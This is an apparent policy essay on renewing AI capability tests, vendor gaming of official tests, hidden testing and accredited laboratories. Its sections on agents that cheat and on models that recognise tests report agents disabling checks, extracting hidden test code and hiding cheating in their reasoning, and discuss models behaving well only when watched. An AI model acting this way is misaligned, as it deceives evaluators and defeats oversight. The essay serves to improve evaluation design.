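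Naam's criticism matters to anyone predicting when AI will replace researchers, but it is less reassuring for a government testing AI models' hacking ability, because the payroll exercise has a checkable answer and resembles METR's tasks more than ordinary office work. Chemistry may be different, since DualChem took 20 months to appear, long enough for more than five doublings, and the best model still got a third of the questions wrong.

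Public bodies can also work on several test suites at once. If a new suite enters an 18-month review every six months, one will eventually come out every six months. But test developers must still write tasks for models that won't exist for a year and a half, and may easily misjudge their difficulty.

A test suite that has become too easy for the best models could still help to assess leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI reported in July 2026 that two of these matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

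### Which parts age first

The tasks in a test usually go out of date first, but limits on computing power can do so almost as quickly without anyone noticing. Evaluators normally limit how many tokens, or small pieces of text, an agent may process during a task. When AISI raised this limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the leading models' estimated time horizon rose from about two hours to 14. The horizon here is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate.

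The size of the effect makes sense because the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a person. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, the ones that distinguish the newest models. In one AISI exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a larger allowance. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. A government could keep its tasks, settings and software the same and get repeatable results, yet underestimate each new model by more than the last. A fixed limit, such as the hundred messages in the payroll test, could cause this.

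More computing power doesn't always raise a model's score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. AISI notes that on the medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual compute limit. The gains seem to be largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. AISI now tests models at several limits and is trying to find the smallest one at which the results stop improving. A public body's rules could require testing up to that point instead of setting a fixed limit.

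Some parts of a harness go out of date faster than others. The parts that start containers and save logs need constant repair, as Inspect shows, but their purpose hardly changes. The part that controls what a model remembers can be out of date within months, as it was for ARC-AGI-3.

Simple scoring rules last longer. Checking whether a model found the payroll code will work however good the model is. A rule that compares models with people may not last, because many human benchmarks stop being useful as models become very good, according to METR's July 2026 note on metrics.

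Staff skills probably stay useful longest. In theory, METR's roughly 1,000 runs for a new model take about a day, but METR says the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Staff spend the extra time finding a setup that suits the model, repairing tasks and checking whether the model cheated. They will need the same skills for the next set of tasks, so a government that must cut spending should protect the team before the tasks.

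### Ways to renew a test

Programs can generate fresh tasks, as NIST's server does for testing encryption algorithms. For the payroll test, a program could change the names, passwords and layout of each network. This would stop a model from memorising answers, but once a model had mastered that kind of network, it would pass every version. ARC-AGI-3 had the same weakness, and it saturated even though its September scores came from tasks that ARC Prize had not fully released. Generated tasks suit slow approval rules, because officials can approve the generator once and let staff produce as many versions as they need.

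AI models can't yet be trusted to write good tests on their own. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so this may change soon.

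Models could already help write problems that are easier to set than to solve, such as finding a code hidden behind a chain of weak passwords. AI might also be used to estimate how long tasks would take people, which *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes as an active area of research. This could save much of the $2.7 million in the earlier example. A public body would then need fewer task writers but more people senior enough to reject bad tasks that look plausible, who are harder to hire on government pay.

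Open-ended scales, such as METR's time horizon, have no maximum score in principle, but METR still ran out of long tasks. Epoch AI's MirrorCode, which asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, may last longer because evaluators can choose a bigger program and already have a working version to check the result against. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on a program that would have taken an engineer weeks. Such scales are good for tracking progress but awkward for purchasing, which normally needs a pass mark, although an agency could set one and raise it over time.

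Ada's testers retired each suite on a fixed date, which worked well for a standard that lasted twelve years. A safer rule for AI would be to start writing a replacement when the best model scores, say, 50 per cent on the current suite, and to retire that suite when the best score reaches 90 per cent. ARC Prize did something similar when it ended its ARC-AGI-2 competition format once entrants passed 85 per cent.

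Testers can keep results comparable by running some models on both the old and new suites. When METR did this in January and combined the new results with its older estimates, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days.

Retiring a test when a model reaches a set score is hard for a finance department to budget for, because nobody knows the date in advance. A government could sign a contract for a reserve set of tests and pay to have it finished when a model reaches the agreed score. It could also offer bounties, as AISI did for new evaluations in November 2024, so that it doesn't have to specify every task before seeing what people can write.

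Testing every model as it appears would show quickly when a test suite was failing, but METR's record suggests that nobody manages to test them all. In May 2026 METR had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a run once the estimate is precise enough, which should make frequent testing cheaper. Continuous testing needs permanent staff and an annual computing budget they can spend without asking permission for each model.

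A public body can probably replace its tests in time if its approval rules reserve the full review for the parts of a test that age slowly. Officials could spend 18 months agreeing on which ability to measure, how to score it and what score triggers a replacement. Staff could then change the tasks, token limits and harness within weeks, as long as they recorded each change. If every new task needs the full review, tests will probably go out of date before they are approved, at least for hacking and software.

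## How do vendors game official tests, and do hidden tests stop them?

A test can lose its value while its tasks are still hard, because vendors may find a way to make a product pass without the ability the test is meant to measure. Vendors gamed official tests long before language models existed. Government and court records describe cases involving medical software, operating systems and cars, and each has a counterpart in AI.

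### Typing in the answers

A 2009 US law created payments for healthcare providers that adopted certified software for patient records. To get the certificate, a vendor had to declare that its product met the government's criteria and pass a test given by an approved private body. One criterion was that the software could look up any standard drug code in a complete database.

In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors of electronic health records software, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit over the software's certificate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the test required only 16 drug codes, and the government alleged that the company had simply typed those 16 into its software. The government also alleged that the software kept inaccurate records of what users did and sometimes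 failed to check for dangerous drug interactions. The settlement included no finding of liability.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's commentary, *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), said the complaint arguably read like a list of hyper-technical criticisms. That may be true of some of the items, but not of the drug codes, because if that allegation was true, the software lacked the ability the test was checking for.

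The industry blog HIStalk pointed out that the test scenarios were public and never changed, so a certifier who watched for the expected outputs had no easy way to detect fraud. The certifier could have prevented this trick by drawing 16 codes at random on the day of the test. The criterion could stay public as long as nobody knew in advance which codes would be drawn. Similarly, NIST's server generates fresh inputs for testing encryption products.

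eClinicalWorks was not the only vendor in trouble. Greenway Health agreed to pay $57.25 million over allegations that it had misrepresented what its software could do, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million*. The government also filed a complaint about false statements by another vendor, NextGen.

### Meeting the letter of the standard

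Microsoft's Windows NT passed NIST's POSIX tests without any cheating, but the certificate meant less than a buyer might have assumed. NIST tested the part of the standard meant to let programmers move their source code between operating systems. That part defined a set of requests that programs could make to the operating system and covered little else.

In the early 1990s the US Coast Guard wanted to replace a computer system whose hardware only one company sold. It invited bids for up to 25,000 networked computers with a POSIX-compliant operating system, and required the database and email programs to "run under the POSIX operating system". Unisys offered Windows NT, which could run programs written for several systems. NIST had certified the component that handled POSIX programs, but the database and email programs in the Unisys bid used Microsoft's own interface, Win32, instead of that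 component.

Two rival bidders protested, and the GSBCA, the board that heard disputes over government computer contracts, ruled against them in *C3, Inc., and Tisoft, Inc. v. General Services Administration* (1995). NIST's witnesses explained that they had tested only the POSIX interface and had no tests for an operating system as a whole. The board reasoned that because Windows NT was a single operating system with a certified POSIX interface, any program running on it was running under a POSIX operating system, even if the program never used the interface.

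The Coast Guard had deliberately not required Unix, so that more companies could compete, and it rated the Unisys bid highest. Nobody had deceived it. But it regarded the database and email as essential to its work, and neither used the interface meant to make programs portable. Route Fifty's *Microsoft aims to fix up NT for buyers of Posix* (1996) put the contract's value at $280 million. Route Fifty's *NT is Posix-compliant, GSBCA decides; ruling raises questions* (1995) reported that Martha Gray, who ran the testing programme at NIST, worried that many purchasing managers did not understand what they were specifying.

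An agency buying AI could make the same mistake. If it asks for a product "containing a model that passed the government's safety test", a supplier could include that model but send most requests to a cheaper one. Secret test questions would not help, because the fault is in the purchasing rule.

### Behaving differently under test

US regulators measured emissions from new cars in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through published patterns of speeding up and slowing down. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and sell well. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that the engineers instead wrote software to recognise the published driving patterns. The car ran its emissions controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where it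 sometimes emitted 35 times as much as the standards allowed.

A few years later, parts of some cars' exhaust systems began to fail. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put too much stress on the exhaust. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and they added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, because nobody turns the wheel during a laboratory test.

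Secret driving patterns might well have defeated the first version of the software. They would have been much less effective against the second, because a car on rollers goes straight ahead whatever the pattern. To defeat that version, regulators would have had to hide that a test was taking place, which is much harder than hiding its content.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised concerns in 2014 after measuring emissions from cars in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. At about the same time, the Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for cheating software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017.

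The official test did not expose the cheating at either company. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City's government, brought the eClinicalWorks lawsuit and received about $30 million from the settlement. A public testing body should therefore budget for checking products in use and listening to their users.

### Memorised questions

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of the 16 drug codes is test material in the training data. A developer can put it there deliberately, but it can also get there by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where people post test questions and answers.

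One way to detect this is to write a fresh version of a public test. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did so in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), matching the new problems to the old ones in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that could better reproduce the old questions word for word tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both versions, so memorisation explained only a small part of the best scores on that test.

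Hidden tests work well against this problem. If the questions have never left the tester's computer, a developer can't train a model on them, even by mistake, so the model can't memorise them.

### Many attempts, one published score

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The website's operators disputed the paper's conclusions.

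Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score. If each score contains random error with a standard deviation of σ, the best will be about 2σ above the true value on average. On a test with 600 questions, such as the DualChem chemistry test, σ is about 2 percentage points for a model that answers half the questions correctly. The developer could then publish a score of about 54 per cent for a model whose true score is 50. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best is partly legitimate, but its score will still be somewhat too high.

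Hiding the questions doesn't stop a developer from submitting several versions of a model and choosing the one that scores best, because the developer never needs to see the questions. The tester has to publish every result or limit the number of attempts. It could also retest the chosen version on new questions before publishing its score.

The version tested may also differ from the version sold. In April 2025 a Llama 4 model reached second place on Chatbot Arena, but it was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta had released for download. This is another reason for testers to record the exact version they tested.

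### Agents that cheat

AI agents can use tools, so they can pass a test in ways that neither the tester nor the developer intended. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman looked for examples in old test logs from the US government's testing centre, where they worked. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the tester implemented it. Some agents found information that gave away the solution, while others exploited a weakness in the scoring.

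| Test | What agents did | Logs with a success due to cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks that their code had to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (hacking) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | 4.8% |

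Most of these rates are too low to change an average score much, although they include only the cheating that the search found. But a few successes on the hardest tasks can matter a lot, as they did when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but the 95 per cent interval was 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

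METR had hidden some of the material that GPT-5.6 Sol found. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent that can run commands may be able to read hidden tests if the files are badly protected.

AISI used a second language model to look for cheating in its hacking tests and published the results in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. All five models tested sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about their cheating did not help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

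It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. NIST's *Background* cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend with capability. The two results may not conflict, because cheating is the only way to score on an impossible task. AISI thinks how a developer trains a model has a substantial effect on cheating.

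Testers can design tasks to make cheating harder. In the payroll test, the harness should check the answer on a separate machine that the model can't reach, and the instructions should state which methods the model may use. Hamin and Edelman recommend setting clear rules, closing loopholes, and using software that helps people search the logs. AISI goes further and has staff review logs by hand for every capability result it publishes. This takes time, and testers have little of it when a new model is about to come out.

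Marking every attempt with cheating as a failure can also mislead, by understating what a model can do. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, and a model that breaks into the scoring system during a hacking test has shown some hacking ability. A government testing for danger should report the number of attempts with cheating, and what the model did in them, next to the official score.

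### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised a test, but a language model may learn to recognise one even if its developers never planned it.

Models train on text from the web, which includes published tests and discussions of how testers work. They can learn that a tidy scenario with an invented company and an easily found password is probably a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 conversations and agent logs drawn from both. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people.

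Later training can then teach a model to behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers reward the model for behaving well in situations they have built, which may look more like tests than like ordinary use. The model earns the same reward whether it learns to behave well in general or only in situations of that kind. Developers also test new versions, fix the failures and test again. Even if nobody intends it or knows about it, this favours any version that passes, including one that is careful only when it recognises a test.

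METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in, though recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was easy to see. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. For a public tester, a clean result could therefore mean either that the developer has fixed the problem or that the test no longer detects it.

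The law is less helpful here than it was with Volkswagen. In that case, prosecutors could show that managers knew about the software and had approved it, and one supervisor told staff not to get caught. If a model learned to game tests during training, there may be no one who knew about it or approved it. NIST has a more practical approach for testers, which is to check whether a result violates the evaluator's intention for the test, regardless of what the model intended.

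### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST's face recognition programme is the longest-running official example of hidden testing in AI. It grew out of FERET, a Defense Department project of the 1990s. Tests of commercial products began in 2000, and since 2017 developers have been able to submit software year-round.

A developer sends NIST its software in a format that NIST specifies, and NIST runs it on NIST computers. The test photographs come from sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police records. NIST can't publish most of them because they show real people. The developer receives error rates but never sees the photographs.

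The software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and returns a similarity score. NIST then chooses a threshold, t, above which two photographs count as the same person. There are two kinds of error:

- False match rate = the share of pairs showing different people that score t or higher.
- False non-match rate = the share of pairs showing the same person that score below t.

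A higher threshold reduces false matches but produces more false non-matches, so a vendor could make either rate look excellent by letting the other get worse. NIST prevents this by setting the false match rate at the same level for every vendor, such as one in a million, and comparing their false non-match rates.

For its 2018 report, NIST tested 127 face recognition algorithms from 39 developers on 26.6 million photographs. When searching a large collection for a person who was in it, the best algorithms failed 0.2 per cent of the time, down from 4 per cent in 2014. By 2025 the best failed roughly 0.1 per cent of the time, and NIST had tested hundreds of algorithms. A 2019 report on 189 algorithms found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others, a result few vendors would have volunteered.

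Other agencies can also use published test results. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused IntelliVision of falsely advertising its face recognition software as among the most accurate available. The commission pointed out that the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best in NIST's results.

Developers may submit prototypes to the programme, so a company can top the rankings with software that it doesn't sell, and a police force may buy something worse under the same brand. NIST warns about this in its reports, but vendors tend to leave the warning out of their sales brochures.

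Still, NIST has kept these tests useful for more than two decades, far longer than any language model test has lasted. Some of the reasons are specific to face recognition. The software is small enough for a vendor to hand over, and it cannot browse the internet or inspect the machine it runs on. Government offices also produce new photographs every day. The test that uses simulated office networks has none of these advantages.

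### AITE

NIST is now applying a similar approach to more general AI models in its AITE programme. In return, participants who supply the hidden datasets learn how well leading models do on them, and those who submit models learn how theirs compare with others. NIST promises to protect the data and the models as controlled government information.

The three initial tasks, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes, all give a model an image with some text and ask for a written answer:

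| Subject | What the model helps with | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Controlling tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome | Checking images of genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognising emergencies in camera images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The last measure combines missed emergencies and false alarms in a single number, weighted by how much each kind of mistake matters.

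These are sensible places to start because the tasks are narrow, software can score them, and the datasets are large enough for precise results. If a model made errors in 10 per cent of the 10,000 genome trials, the margin of sampling error would be about 0.6 percentage points either way. But the tasks provide little evidence about whether a model could attack a computer network, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that results may not carry over to new data and tasks.

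NIST plans four phases. In the current phase, it is accepting very few new tests and models while it works out how to handle outside participants. It intends to accept a small number in the second phase, mainly to try out different kinds of task, and a large number in the third. In the fourth, it intends to keep expanding as needs change. It eventually aims for a fully automated system with hundreds of tasks. NIST gives no dates for the later phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many people take part.

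AITE's evaluation period opened in August 2026, but its overview still lists only one model, "Example Model 1", an open-source model released in the autumn of 2025. NIST says it will name the models on its leaderboard and publish summary reports at least once a year, so there is time for this to improve. AITE tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and will need to work much faster to keep up with frontier developers. So far, it has mainly shown that NIST can host hidden tests, and it is not yet clear whether developers of the strongest models will submit their models.

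### When the model runs on its owner's computers

Hidden testing is simplest when the tester has the product. Most of the strongest AI models run only on computers that their developers control or rent, so testers send questions over the internet and the developer can record every one. The developer won't receive the marking scheme, but it can pay experts to work out the answers, or it may accidentally include the questions in later training data.

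Scale has kept DualChem's questions private, but some developers of the models it tested probably have them in their records. Perhaps nobody has misused them, but neither Scale nor the government can easily prove that.

The most secure option is for the developer to hand over the model, as face recognition companies do. The government would need enough computing power to run a frontier model, and it would have to protect its copy very well because the model is extremely valuable. AITE's example model doesn't need that protection because anyone can download it.

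A contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions is much cheaper, but the tester has to trust the developer to follow it. Specialised hardware can encrypt data so that even the machine's owner can't read it, which may eventually make compliance easier to check. Developers might object because they could no longer monitor their own systems for misuse.

The tester can also check for leaks by putting an invented name and an arbitrary number in some of the questions, then giving later models the name and seeing whether they supply the number. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the developer had trained on the test, but a wrong answer would prove little, since the developer might have removed the invented details. A careful tester would therefore treat any question it had sent to a developer's computers as less reliable for later tests, and keep a fresh set for the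 most important decisions.

### Mistakes that outsiders can't see

Many people read public tests and find errors in them. Karish (1996) wrote in *POSIX/Unix conformance* that anyone could buy NIST's POSIX tests for $4,500 and read the source code, and that NIST was good about fixing mistakes that customers reported. Karish worked for a testing laboratory and used the tests regularly.

AI tests contain many mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) checked 5,700 questions from a popular public test of general knowledge and estimated that about 6.5 per cent contained errors. More than half of the virology questions it checked had a problem. If the test had been hidden, outside virologists could not have objected to those questions, and a developer would have seen only a disappointing score.

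Testing arrangements can be secret too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government has refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing of AI models, so outsiders can't assess even the general method.

A public body can keep its live questions secret and still release the scoring rules, the harness and a few sample questions from the start. It can publish the full set when it retires a test, as examination boards do with old papers. Until then, a small group of outside experts could check the live questions under a confidentiality agreement, and a vendor could ask them to review a result it disputes. Publishing old questions would also let researchers find out whether the body had been making the same mistake for years.

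### What a score gives away

A developer can learn about a hidden test even if it sees nothing except its scores. Suppose a test has 600 yes-or-no questions and reports exact results. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits random answers. If they score above half, they keep the answers, and if they score below half, they reverse them all. Either way they now have a set that is very slightly better than chance. After many submissions, they take the majority answer to each question. The expected score is roughly:

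score ≈ Φ(0.8 × √(k / n))

Here k is the number of submissions, n is the number of questions, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A person who has learned nothing about the subject can expect to score about 63 per cent with 100 submissions and about 79 per cent with 600.

Few companies would do this deliberately. But a developer that tries many small changes and keeps those that raise its score is doing something similar, and may believe its model is improving.

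The simplest defence is to limit submissions, as NIST does by restricting how often a face recognition developer can enter. Testers can also report rounded scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed giving developers a new score only when they beat their previous best by a clear margin, so that they learn nothing from small random gains. Testers can also keep two hidden sets, using one for routine feedback and the other only for official results. All of these make the test less useful to honest developers, who want detailed and frequent feedback. A government that mainly wants to decide whether a model is dangerous should accept that drawback, while a programme like AITE, which exists partly to help developers, may reasonably give them more feedback.

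### Testing outside the laboratory

None of these precautions shows whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic by removing obvious clues, such as a server named "target" or a company with no history. They can also build tests from records of real work, with private details removed. This probably helps, but models will improve at noticing the clues that remain.

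The Volkswagen researchers solved the problem by measuring cars in ordinary use. For AI, this would mean applying the same scoring rule to test sessions and to a sample of real ones. If a model deletes a failing check in 1 per cent of programming tests but in 5 per cent of comparable real sessions, the tests understate how often it does so. The comparison would have to allow for differences in the work, since real users set vaguer tasks than testers do.

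Only the developer and its customers normally have those records. METR says nobody can tell from traditional pre-release testing whether a model has simply become better at evading monitoring, because this requires deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI chose to tell METR about incidents during its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A public body with excellent hidden tests but no right to such information would still depend on the company choosing to share it.

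## Can accredited private laboratories do the testing?

A government that owns good tests can let private laboratories run them, as NIST does for cryptography. Laboratories can hire faster than a public body and pay specialists more, and the vendor covers the cost. But the vendor usually also chooses the laboratory, so governments rely on accreditation to make the results trustworthy.

### How a laboratory gets accredited

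Most accreditation bodies judge laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017. Its requirements are general because it covers laboratories that measure lead in drinking water as well as those that test encryption chips. A laboratory must employ competent staff, use methods it has shown to work, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and keep records that would let others repeat the test. It must also identify risks to its impartiality, including financial ones, and reduce them. The standard doesn't forbid a laboratory from taking payment from the company whose product it tests.

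In the United States, NIST accredits laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). The laboratory pays a fee and lists the tests it wants its accreditation to cover. NVLAP sends technical experts to read the laboratory's procedures, question its staff and watch them carry out some of the tests. If these assessors find departures from the standard, the laboratory has to correct them. The assessors normally return about every two years. Kemmerer used NVLAP as a model in a 1988 guide to setting up testing programmes, and advised planners to decide which tests a laboratory should demonstrate and whether the assessor should bring instruments.

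Many laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to several of them and compares their answers. A common way to score a laboratory is:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value, and σ is the spread the organiser considers reasonable. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a z below −3 or above 3 is a failure. Suppose an organiser sent several laboratories the same AI model and large set of simulated office networks, with an accepted success rate of 50 per cent and a σ of 6 points. A laboratory that reported 44 per cent would have a z of −1 and pass. One that reported 29 per cent would have a z of −3.5 and fail, probably because its staff had not tried hard enough to bring out what the model could do.

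Accreditation therefore shows that a laboratory has sound procedures and followed them while experts watched. It may also show that the laboratory got the right answer for a known sample. It doesn't show that later results will be right, especially since laboratories usually know which sample is the proficiency test. Nor does it show that the test is worth running. A competent laboratory could have passed the Infineon chips that generated weak keys, because nothing in the test requirements would have exposed the fault.

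### The client chooses the tester

A vendor hires a laboratory to get a certificate. A strict laboratory finds more faults, which take time and money to fix, and the vendor can hire a different one next year. This pressure can affect the results without anyone lying, because a laboratory can read an ambiguous requirement generously or stop looking for faults a day earlier.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some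 of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which one helped most. It also relied on measuring a chimney again to get a definite number, which is harder to do with a language model. But it is strong evidence that auditors behave differently when the client doesn't pick them.

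Frontier AI probably makes the problem worse because there are so few clients. An evaluator that loses one frontier developer loses a large part of its market, whereas a water laboratory has many other customers. Evaluators also depend on good relations with developers to get access to the next model, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, so even an evaluator that takes no money has a reason to be tactful.

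### Government evaluators and the Orange Book

The US government once avoided the payment problem by evaluating the security of commercial products itself. In August 1983 a centre at the National Security Agency published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for secure computer systems. Its classes ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, which required a formally verified design. Government staff and colleagues from government-funded research centres reviewed each product and assigned it a class.

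Government evaluators could be strict with powerful companies. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that an early draft named IBM's security product RACF as an example of class C2. In 1984 the evaluators gave it only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system down too much. A laboratory that depended on IBM's fees would have found it much harder to give that rating.

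But the evaluators had little reason to finish quickly or to limit what they asked for. The Orange Book required controls on access to "named objects", and vendors and evaluators could not agree on what counted as one. They argued about such questions in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries over fifteen years. One entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand design documents that the book did not require for the lower security classes, so vendors hired people to write documents that their developers didn't use.

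According to Lipner's history, the evaluators completed 20 evaluations in the first seven years and 76 in the first fifteen, including repeat evaluations of new versions. In their busiest year, 1994, they completed 17. Slow evaluation was one cause of the low numbers, and weak demand was another. Few customers wanted the most secure systems, and Digital Equipment cancelled one in 1990 because it thought the market was too small. The numbers rose after a 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems.

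Lipner reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later ran Microsoft's programme for secure software development, so his account is partly a vendor's view of the evaluators. He does credit the book with getting most major vendors to seek C2 evaluations and making them more aware of security, but he concludes that it did more harm than good.

### Commercial laboratories and the Common Criteria

European countries had set up their own schemes, so a vendor selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to have its product evaluated twice. In the late 1990s, governments agreed to replace their separate schemes with a shared one, the Common Criteria. By 2014, 17 countries ran evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results. Commercial laboratories, paid by vendors, do most of the evaluation work. A national body then reviews the evaluation and issues the certificate. In the United States, NVLAP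 accredits the laboratories.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, was the best-known critic of this arrangement. In his textbook *Security Engineering*, he argued that vendors shop around for the laboratory likely to give them the least trouble, and he doubted that national bodies would punish a lax one. Vendors also have a good deal of control over which security claims the laboratory checks.

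In 2008 Anderson, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch showed that they could tap two models of card payment terminal widely used in Britain and record customers' card details and PINs. The banking industry had described the terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria. A laboratory had evaluated them, but no national body had certified them, and the industry would not publish the laboratory's report.

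Defenders of the scheme can reply that this case supports them, since the terminals had bypassed the government review that is supposed to catch poor laboratory work. They also say that a certificate only confirms the vendor's claims, so buyers have to read them, and that member countries check one another's certification bodies. These replies are reasonable, but few buyers read a long technical document before choosing a payment terminal, and a national body that reviews paperwork can miss the same faults as the laboratory.

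Lipner's evidence is more damaging because it concerns products that completed the whole evaluation. They fared no better under attack than other products. Members of the scheme eventually concluded that their detailed examinations brought no benefit and replaced them with narrower tests of specified features. In early 2014 the American scheme decided that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

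Early Common Criteria evaluations used much the same methods as Orange Book evaluations, with extensive documents and frequent arguments about interpretation. Replacing government staff with private laboratories changed who paid and let many more countries take part, but it didn't help much if the evaluations were a poor way to find weaknesses.

### Ciber and the voting machines

Voting machines are a clearer case of laboratory failure. Until 2006, an association of state election officials approved the laboratories, and manufacturers paid the laboratories to test their machines. The digital rights group EFF described the process as largely closed to outsiders.

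The Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, was then taking over. By law, NIST had to recommend laboratories to it, but Hancock (2007) explained in *Testimony Before the U.S. Election Assistance Commission* that NVLAP's document reviews and site visits would take too long. The commission therefore set up a quicker interim programme for Ciber, SysTest and Wyle, three laboratories already doing the work. It accredited SysTest and Wyle in August 2006.

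The U.S. Election Assistance Commission did not accredit Ciber, which had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. According to *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* (Wilkey, 2007), the commission required Ciber to develop its own standard tests instead of relying on test plans suggested by manufacturers, and to introduce checks that it had carried out every required test. In January 2007, *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007) reported that Ciber had not been following its own quality procedures and could not document all the required tests.

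By then the country had held the November 2006 elections. According to the news report *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab*, the commission had not told local officials about its decision. Ciber had still been allowed to certify software fixes, including some for Maryland's electronic voter lists. California and other states had relied on a Ciber report that dismissed security flaws computer scientists had demonstrated.

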